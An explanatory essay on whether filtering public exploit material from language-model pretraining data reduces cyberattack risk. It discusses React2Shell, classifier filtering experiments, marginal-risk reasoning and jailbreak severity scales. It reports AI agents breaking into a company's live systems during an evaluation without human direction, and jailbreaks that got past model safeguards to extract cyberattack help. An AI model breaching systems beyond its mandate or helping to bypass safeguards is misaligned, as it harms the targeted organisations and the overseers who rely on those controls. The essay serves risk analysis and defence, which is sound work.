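# Public Exploits and the Value of Filtering Them from AI Training Data

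## What would be filtered, and why does public availability matter?

Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which includes a great deal of material about breaking into computers. Security researchers post working attacks, archives collect them, and free toolkits package them so that a user has to do little more than name a target. A developer who worries about helping criminals can delete such pages before training a model, a practice called pretraining data filtering. The best-known experiments with it concern biological and chemical weapons. Its value is harder to assess for computer attacks because anyone can download the material, and people disagree about whether deleting it from training data makes anybody safer.

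### From a flaw to a public exploit

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the mistake to do something the software's owner did not allow. A packaged exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in the web-programming library React, appeared less than a week after the flaw was privately reported, and the dates are unusually well documented.

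On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta through its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for such reports. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to the timeline in React's (2025) advisory, Meta's researchers confirmed the report on 30 November. A fix existed by 1 December, and the React team then worked with hosting companies to check it and roll it out. The fix and the flaw were made public together on 3 December, with the flaw numbered CVE-2025-55182 and given the maximum severity score of 10. CVE numbers come from a public catalogue whose mission, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*, is to identify, define and catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Vectra AI's *CVE explained* cites a count of 48,185 new entries in 2025 and more than 308,000 in all. An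 entry describes a flaw but need not include a way to exploit it.

Before Davidson's report, React2Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. People use the term loosely. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability", one of which depends on whether a fix exists when the vulnerability becomes public, regardless of what the maintainers knew. From 3 December React2Shell was an N-day, a disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. According to WithSecure's *Time to next exploit*, N-days stay open because developers can offer a patch but usually cannot make anyone install it.

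A proof of concept, or PoC, demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, often causing only a crash and not providing a usable attack. Several supposed PoCs for React2Shell spread soon after disclosure, but Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many were not genuine. These worked only against a server whose developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, yet some vulnerability aggregators had passed them on. A genuine PoC began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, and the security company Rapid7 confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that it worked. Rapid7 reported in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that on 5 December Davidson's own PoC was out, the US government had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack, and a Metasploit module was available. Metasploit is Rapid7's free, open-source framework for running exploits against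 remote machines, and a module is an exploit packaged in its standard format. This module came from a community contributor, according to Rapid7's *React2shell Module*, and shipped in the regular release the following week.

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of disclosure, before any genuine PoC was public, though these attempts may not have succeeded and some may have relied on the fake PoCs. Other attackers clearly copied the public exploit. By 8 December, Rapid7's decoy servers were recording attacks that used the same technique as the PoC of 4 December, now with malicious payloads. GreyNoise's *React2Shell exploitation consolidates* reports that the Metasploit module contributed to the rapid uptake.

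Rapid7 described the code of 4 December as a weaponised proof-of-concept exploit, a phrase that conflates proofs of concept with exploits. In *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark of how models handle security requests, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with an older flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis of that flaw explains that poor error handling lets the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker, which proves the bug is real but gives an attacker nothing more. A public exploit for the same flaw opens a remote command line on the server. As Saebo and colleagues point out, public repositories use the two terms inconsistently, so a filter meant to delete exploits and keep harmless crash demonstrations could not rely on the labels.

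Material of this kind is plentiful and easy to find. Exploit-DB is a free archive that a security training company maintains for vulnerability researchers and penetration testers (people whom an organisation hires to attack its own systems). Metasploit gained 139 modules from 66 contributors in 2025, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up*. Defenders use both when they decide what to patch first. CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, part of a scheme for ranking vulnerabilities, has a category called "Public PoC" and lists Exploit-DB and Metasploit as typical places to look. PoCs are often published quickly. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that 56% of the 1,665 CVEs it analysed had a PoC in less than seven days. Those CVEs are a small part of the catalogue, and the share may well be lower among obscure flaws because fewer people bother to demonstrate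 them.

### What a model learns and what it looks up

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Knowledge in the weights is what the model can later produce when given only a question. Some of this knowledge is close to memorised text, but much of it is more general, such as the ability to recognise a certain kind of bug.

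A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in mid-2025 has no knowledge of React2Shell in its weights. With a web search tool, however, it can read React's advisory or the Metasploit module and work with the text as if a user had pasted it in. Putting outside text into a model's context while it works is called retrieval. A pretraining filter affects what the model learns in its weights but removes nothing from the web. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering biological-threat text, also distinguishes knowledge a model has internalised from information supplied in context, for example through search.

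### How a filter works

Modern training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many to sort by hand. The developer trains a classifier, a small model that scores each document for harmfulness. The developer then deletes every document above a chosen threshold and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. Pretraining from scratch takes most of the computation, but developers accept this because making a finished model forget tends to leave traces of the harmful knowledge or damage other abilities. Filtering can add little computation. *Deep Ignorance* used a list of suspect terms to pick out candidate documents and ran a classifier only on those, which took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training.

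*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. The team had no labelled documents to test a classifier on, so they had a language model write answers to dangerous questions as harmful examples and answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, but running it over a whole training collection would have cost too much. A far smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, scored 0.94, and the team used it to scan the whole collection.

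They then pretrained models in pairs, one on the unfiltered collection and one on the filtered, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They measured harmful knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction, which is correct for the margin over chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. At the same threshold, tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant drop.

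The unfiltered model scored only a little above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin. Picking the right option on a test is also a loose proxy for helping someone build a weapon. A side result is more troubling for anyone who wants to copy the method. The Sonnet classifier had performed best in the trial, but when the team added it as a second check on what the small classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the weapons score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic ones they had used for testing. A classifier can therefore do well in testing but fail to filter a real corpus usefully, and the developer finds out only by training a model. The team also left open how much of the lost knowledge would return through later fine-tuning or through prompts that supply examples.

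Newer filters can remove part of a document and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that works on individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads. It still warns that filtering with classifiers is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. Text about exploits is dual-use almost by definition, since penetration testers and attackers use the same information.

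### The proposal to leave out hacking

The Anthropic experiment did not touch computer security. A proposal to filter that subject had already appeared in Shay Ben-Moshe's *On excluding dangerous information from training* (2023), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Ben-Moshe, who posts as ShayBenMoshe, has a doctorate in mathematics and a background in cybersecurity research, and the post is specific about what should go:

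- particular vulnerabilities and exploits, including all CVEs;
- whole classes of vulnerability, such as heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory;
- exploit mitigations, the defences that compilers and operating systems put in an attacker's way, such as shuffling where a program sits in memory;
- exploitation techniques, including those for getting past such defences;
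- tools, among them Metasploit, the code-analysis program IDA, and fuzzers, which feed software malformed input to see what breaks.

Ben-Moshe says it is more debatable whether to filter the source code of heavily attacked software, such as the networking part of Linux, or technical accounts of real incidents.

Ben-Moshe thinks a classifier should find public exploits easily, and it need not catch every page, because models learn slowly from examples and a few that slip through will teach them little. Ben-Moshe also argues that most users never need the material and that, because it is fairly self-contained, a model trained without it should be about as good at everything else. Developers who fear lawsuits or bad publicity have their own reasons to drop it. A criminal facing a filtered model would have to train another or get hold of the weights and fine-tune them, and either takes expertise,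 money and time. A filtered model that turned against its developers would also have less knowledge of how to break into systems. Ben-Moshe adds that the moment was good for setting a norm and that the rule would make a convenient first test for regulating training data, but says filtering would not remove all the risks from near-term models and would do little about superintelligence.

The claim that this material is "easy to detect" is the most open to doubt. When Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to rate, on a four-step scale, how close various PoCs came to a working attack, pairs of ratings matched exactly only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a PoC was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Ben-Moshe's list avoids this problem by deleting nearly everything, including harmless crash demonstrations. In the comments, one reader objected that a model ignorant of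 security would write insecure code. Ben-Moshe agreed that knowledge of common vulnerabilities should probably stay, at least for models that write code, but maintained that details of specific recent flaws could be removed. A person or classifier would still have to separate the two.

The proposal also assumes that filtered models would not recover the missing knowledge soon. Ben-Moshe recognized that a model could do so if it were independent enough to find the information online and could learn quickly from what it read, or if it were capable enough to reinvent it. Both abilities seemed further off than the point at which models would become dangerous for other reasons, so a filter could give safety researchers some extra years.

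That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it is now out of date. Saebo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation and with no human directing them. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and produced working exploits overnight for engineers with no security background. These cases show that models already have the independence Ben-Moshe expected in the future, but neither case tested a filtered model, so neither proves that one could get as far on retrieval alone.

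### One search away

The most obvious objection to filtering public exploits is that they are easy to find online. Exploit-DB and Metasploit stay online even if a developer removes them from a training collection, so an attacker can still look them up, and so can a model with a search tool. This would be true even if the filter were perfect and left no trace of the subject in the model's weights.

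The objection contains two separate claims. One is that a model adds nothing to search, so an attacker who can download the React2Shell module does no better with a model than without one. The React2Shell timeline gives some reason to doubt this. For roughly the first 30 hours, a search could easily turn up fake exploits, and a model might supply the skill needed to tell a fake from a real one.

The other claim is that filtering removes no capability, because a filtered model that can search will do whatever an unfiltered one does. This is a comparison between two models, and it depends on whether training on thousands of exploits teaches a model anything it couldn't get by reading one when needed. If either claim is true, the filter does nothing to prevent misuse, so a defender of filtering has to rebut both.

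## How is the marginal value of a filter worked out?

Subtraction can test both claims, but each needs a different pair of numbers. Whether a model adds anything to search depends on its uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the baseline. The baseline is everything the attacker could use anyway, including search engines, public tools, other people and other models. Whether a filter achieves anything depends on how much more an attacker achieves with the unfiltered model than with the filtered one. A filter may not remove all of the uplift, so treating the uplift as the filter's effect can overstate what the filter achieves.

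### The formula

The marginal value of a filter is the harm prevented by filtering one model while everything else stays available. Attackers differ a great deal in skill and in the damage they do, so the sum goes group by group:

*marginal value = the sum, over all groups of attackers, of attempts × (success rate with the unfiltered model − success rate with the filtered model) × harm per success*

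Take a group of moderately skilled criminals who attack systems that still have a known flaw. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Successes per 1,000 attempts (invented) | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 20 |
| Unfiltered model | 80 | 100 |
| Filtered model | 30 | 90 |

With search, the unfiltered model's uplift is 100 − 20 = 80 successes. The filter prevents only 100 − 90 = 10 of them, leaving 70. Without search, it prevents 80 − 30 = 50.

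Everyone in the right-hand column could download the public exploits, but the criminals with no model still succeeded only 20 times in 1,000, perhaps because the code did not fit the target's software version and they could not repair it. So a model may still help attackers even when an exploit is public. However, an uplift of 80 does not prove that a filter helps, because most of it may come from general programming skill, which the filter does not remove.

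For public exploits, the right-hand column usually applies, because even if the developer gives the model no search tool, the user can find a page and paste it in. The left-hand column applies when the model runs on a network with no internet access or the user doesn't know what to look for. An experimenter who tested both models without search and applied the result to ordinary attackers would overstate the filter's value by a factor of five.

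The uplift is the most that a filter can remove. An attacker can always ignore an unhelpful model and go back to searching, so the success rate with the filtered model should not fall below the baseline. The filter therefore cannot prevent more than the 80 successes that the model added, and it would be worth nothing if the uplift were zero. When the uplift is large, the filter could remove all, some or none of it, and only a test of a filtered model can narrow that down.

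Suppose the criminals make 5,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $40,000. With search, the filter prevents 50 successes a year, or $2 million of harm. Suppose a state-backed team also makes 50 attempts a year and does $20 million of damage per success. If the filter prevents 2 of the team's successes per 1,000 attempts, it prevents another $2 million of harm a year on average. That is half the total, even though a change of 2 in 1,000 is far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

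The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, which is a strong assumption about a technology that automates work. If the filter slowed the criminals enough to cut their attempts from 5,000 to 4,500, their successes would fall from 500 to 405. A study that measured only success rates would miss nearly half of the 95 successes prevented.

### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk is a difference from a baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

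For a filter on public exploits, the choice is mostly between a search engine, public attack tools and another unfiltered model. The next table extends the invented example. It assumes that attackers have search and use whatever works best, and that the two models' own success rates stay at 100 and 90.

| Best alternative to the model (invented) | Successes per 1,000 | Model's uplift | Successes the filter prevents |
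|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Search engine and public attack tools | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Slightly weaker unfiltered model | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Equally good unfiltered model | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the public tools halves the model's uplift but does not change the filter's value. The filtered model still gives attackers 90 successes, more than any alternative, so they still lose 10 successes. The filter starts to lose value only when an alternative beats the filtered model. On these assumptions, Metasploit is a weaker argument against filtering than a good unfiltered rival model is.

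### The marginal-risk framework

The fullest statement of this reasoning comes from a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run offline and train further. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. It criticizes studies that repeatedly showed a model could produce dangerous information but did not check whether that information was already online.

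The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, one for each kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that open models raise the risk.

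Kapoor and colleagues examined one cybersecurity threat, the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their defences so that one flaw did not expose the whole system. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability discovery with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because looking for vulnerabilities is often legitimate and a developer monitoring its users would struggle to tell malicious users from legitimate ones. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

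Kapoor and colleagues say that malware needs a separate analysis, and they criticise other researchers for lumping different cyber threats together, so their conclusion should not be extended to exploits in general. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That last assumption looks much weaker now that models can build working exploits on their own.

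Under the framework, a technology can still add risk when an older one already allowed the same harm. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without consent, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable risk because they let people with no skill make such images of a specific person. Similarly, Metasploit has existed for years, but the risk a model adds depends on how many more people can succeed with its help.

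Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the current world, including hypothetical ones. The same model trained on filtered data is one such baseline, so their framework can be applied to filters with little change. But it cannot settle whether to filter because, as they acknowledge, it has no mechanism for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks. The formula above has the same gap, since it leaves out whatever defenders lose.

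### When each release raises the baseline

AI companies have since written marginal risk into their rules. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon's threshold for offensive cyber operations was material uplift beyond public research or existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft compared its models with available tools and information, including open-weight models. Meta's threshold was stricter about causation, since a model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.

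OpenAI and Anthropic said they might weaken their own safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI said it would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as permitting comparison with open models when a company decides on security mitigations, but they find it unclear whether the code also permits this for safety mitigations. A pretraining filter is presumably a safety mitigation. Under a related principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company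 persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

They worry most that the baseline moves. If each company adds a little risk to what its rivals have already released, every step can look acceptable while the total climbs, which they compare to slowly boiling a frog. As an invented example, suppose a developer may skip the filter whenever its model adds no more than 10 successes per 1,000 to the best alternative. Attackers using search alone start at 20 successes per 1,000. The first model raises that to 30, the next to 40, and the eighth to 100. All eight models pass the test, yet attackers succeed five times as often as they did at the start.

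A baseline frozen at 20 would have flagged the second model, but it would also keep flagging new models after they had stopped making any difference. A ninth model at 100 would show an uplift of 80, even though attackers could get the same help from the eighth and filtering the ninth would prevent nothing. A regulator needs a frozen baseline to measure how far the danger has grown, while a developer needs a current one to decide whether its own filter will stop any attacks.

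This has already happened quickly with cyber capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it limited the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, they analysed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that could also build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the comparison. In the same month CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a separate evaluation of how well GLM-5.3 handles cyber tasks.

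An analyst who put GLM-5.3 in the baseline would find less uplift in every later model of similar ability, even though those models would be no less capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives this kind of shift as one reason thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set. It notes that what counts as an advanced capability today may be commonplace defensive practice later.

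A filter can still be useful when another model is unfiltered. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that would have to hold before a company could drop its safeguards without increasing misuse. Attackers would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. In the invented example, an equally good unfiltered rival reduced the filter's value from 10 to 0 because every attacker switched. If half of them stayed with the filtered model out of habit or ignorance, the average success rate would be 95 and the filter would still prevent 5. Combining models can also weaken a filter, because an attacker might get the missing exploit knowledge from a weak unfiltered model and use a strong filtered one for the harder reasoning.

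The comparison is also hard to make. A company can misjudge a rival's capabilities from its publicity, and may not know what protections the rival has. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour may not reveal measures taken before deployment, and a pretraining filter is one of these. A developer could therefore drop its own filter because it wrongly believed a rival had none.

Even an accurately measured marginal value can mislead when several developers offer similar models. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Similarly, if five developers offer equally good unfiltered models, filtering only one prevents nothing, while filtering all five prevents 10 successes per 1,000 in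 the invented example. A developer that considers only its own marginal value will never be the first to filter. In a framework quoted by Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind accepts that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a good argument for a common rule, but the benefit may be small for public exploits, because attackers would still have the filtered models and a search engine.

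### A severity scale built on the baseline

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, depends on this kind of comparison. The scale grew out of a dispute in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and other companies reported that they had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). People continued to disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

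Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the company's review, conducted with the government and Amazon, found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The uplift from the jailbreak was close to zero if the baseline includes those models, but could have been substantial if it includes only a search engine.

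Anthropic proposed the scale when it restored access and later published a fuller draft. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information, such as scanners, fuzzers and public exploit frameworks;
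- breadth, or how many different targets and attack types it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak technique.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring it and rates it as informational, however broad or easy to use it may be. Anthropic also lowers the score if a jailbroken model produces many candidate exploits and most of them fail, because an expert still has to pick out the good ones.

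Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would score high, because Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it then. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would score zero, because Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, but "the baseline moved", as Anthropic puts it, and so the score changed.

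The example is persuasive about finding Log4Shell, but a model might still help an attacker a good deal in getting an exploit to work on a particular company's unpatched server. Anthropic seems to agree. Its safeguards for Fable 5 block automatic exploit generation, partly because attackers can build exploits from public vulnerability reports.

In the invented example, capability gain corresponds to the uplift of 80, not the 10 that the filter prevents. A score of zero is therefore useful evidence against a filter, at least for that task and date, because a filter cannot remove help that the model does not give. A high score is much weaker evidence for a filter. It shows that the unprotected model is dangerous, but a filtered version with a search tool might be nearly as dangerous.

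The draft is also vulnerable to the boiling-frog problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces an earlier wording that counted other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. Under that wording, each release of a poorly protected model lowers the score of the next jailbreak of another model. Anthropic does let reviewers raise a final score above the calculated one if the rubric underestimates the real risk, but they may never lower it.

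Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, calls the criteria a reasonable start but expects them to have the same failings as CVSS, the scoring system that gave React2Shell its 10. CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. A jailbreak score would also be the same for a customer-service chatbot and for an agent with free access to a company's live systems. The newsletter also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale that others use to judge their models.

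That objection is especially serious for capability gain, because the score depends on what the assessor includes in the baseline, and a developer whose model has just been jailbroken benefits from including more. Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI and has dealt with several developers over jailbreak reports, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. The latest proposal keeps the rating within the industry. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, again with capability gain among the criteria.

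## How much do public exploits help attackers who use no AI?

Security researchers argued about publishing exploits long before anyone trained a language model on them, and several groups have measured what attackers do after exploit code is published. Those measurements, and tests of how well the code works, show what attackers can do without a model.

### Do attacks rise after publication?

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 CVEs and found that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Over the six years of the study, 3,164 got an exploit. The median wait was two days and the mean was 91, so exploit code tends to appear either almost at once or much later.

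The most detailed study of what happens after exploit code is published is the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, commissioned it and supplied scan data from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, which makes security devices, contributed records of detected attacks. Of almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% were attacked, and 1.3% had both exploit code and attacks. By those figures, attackers targeted about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the rest. The first report in the series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, used older data and found that flaws with public code were seven times as likely to be attacked.

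Among the flaws that attackers did use, those with public code accounted for nearly 15 times as much detected activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws are so simple that nobody needs code to exploit them, so Cyentia repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine. The gap grew to nearly 30 times.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of publishing exploits. A flaw in a popular web server attracts researchers who want to demonstrate it and criminals who want to use it, and both groups would be interested even if neither saw the other's work. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) relies on this shared interest when it treats the number of exploit repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub as a sign of how much interest a CVE attracts. For that purpose, it includes repositories with no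 working code.

The way researchers count attacks also inflates the ratios. Network sensors mostly recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern that somebody has to write, and a public exploit shows the writer what to look for. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which draws on similar sensors, acknowledges that they miss attacks that have no signature. Sensors could therefore record more attacks on flaws with public exploits even if the true numbers were equal. They also record attempts, including those on machines that don't have the flaw, and cannot reliably distinguish criminals from researchers running scans.

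Evidence about timing is somewhat better. When exploit code came out before the patch, Cyentia found, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. An earlier volume had put the shift at 47 days, but the two curves keep diverging, so the figure grows with the period observed. Cyentia then tested two explanations under which early publication would help defenders:

- Early code might prompt organisations to fix the flaw sooner. In the first year they in fact took an average of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did.
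- Early code might only help defenders notice attacks that were already under way. If so, detections should spike when a new signature goes live, but less than 0.2% of all detected activity fell on that first day. Signatures also took longer to appear when the exploit preceded the patch.

Cyentia goes too far in saying it ruled out every other explanation for the shift, because it didn't test whether the two groups of flaws differed from the start. Exploit code sometimes appears before a patch because someone has caught attackers already using the flaw, and in those cases the attacks led to the publication.

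Comparing the same flaws before and after the code appears would avoid that problem. The first Cyentia report found that detections jumped five-fold when exploit code was released. This suggests that the code helps attackers, but news coverage and new detection signatures can arrive in the same week and could also raise detections.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared two ways of announcing a vulnerability. The discoverer can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or first tell the software's maker or security companies in private (limited disclosure). Using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, they found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more of the target population and begin sooner. The effect was larger when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps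 because attackers choose to attack when defenders are busy.

The total number of attacks, however, was about the same under both policies. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended earlier. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, after which attackers move on. Their study compares routes of disclosure rather than the effect of exploit code, and the comparison is not randomised because discoverers choose the route. The study is still a good reason not to assume that public exploit code multiplies the attacks on a flaw by 15.

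Earlier attacks do more damage even if their number stays the same. In Cyentia's data, organisations took 97 days to fix half of their affected systems when the patch came first. Twice as many systems would be vulnerable to an attack on the first day as to one 97 days later.

The weight that forecasters give to public exploit code is the easiest of these findings to misread. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a statistical model to replace the mix of expert opinion, severity scores and incomplete data that companies used to decide what to patch. EPSS now estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* describes the third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each CVE, and reports that published exploit code contributed more to the predictions than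 any other group of facts. The fifth version, released in June 2026, still uses published exploit code and has a better classifier for recognising it, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

EPSS would predict attacks just as well if public exploit code didn't help attackers and were only a sign of which flaws attract wide interest. The most influential input in its third version was the number of references in a flaw's CVE entry, and adding references presumably doesn't cause attacks.

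The clearest evidence that public exploits cause attacks is that attackers have copied them directly, as with React2Shell. Together with the timing results, this copying makes it very likely that public exploits cause some attacks and make others happen sooner. None of these studies gives a credible estimate of how many.

### How quickly attackers move

Reports of "time to exploit" differ by months because they measure the time between different events. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the work of its incident-response arm Mandiant, gives a mean measured from the patch's release. Rapid7 (2026) measures from a CVE's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, measures from publication to the first evidence of exploitation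 and covers many flaws that CISA's list omits.

| Tracker | What it measures | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Patch to first exploitation, mean | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication to CISA's list, median | 8.5 days | 5.0 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first known exploitation, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

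All three have fallen. The Mandiant mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It is now negative, which means that exploitation begins, on average, before a patch exists. This may not be true of most flaws, since a few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull the average down. In VulnCheck's wider collection, 23% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

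Attackers who strike before disclosure can't be relying on a public exploit, and some never need one. Bettini (2026) reports in *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware were first discovered through zero-day attacks. Roughly a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs involved evidently wrote their own or bought them privately. Public code is more useful to later attackers. Help Net Security describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited after it.

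Disclosures have grown much faster than attacks. VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited ones. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. By November, Empirical Security was reporting that disclosures had more than tripled during the year and that the number of exploited flaws had not kept pace. Something other than a shortage of known flaws evidently holds attackers back, whether skill, time, or a lack of interest in most disclosed flaws.

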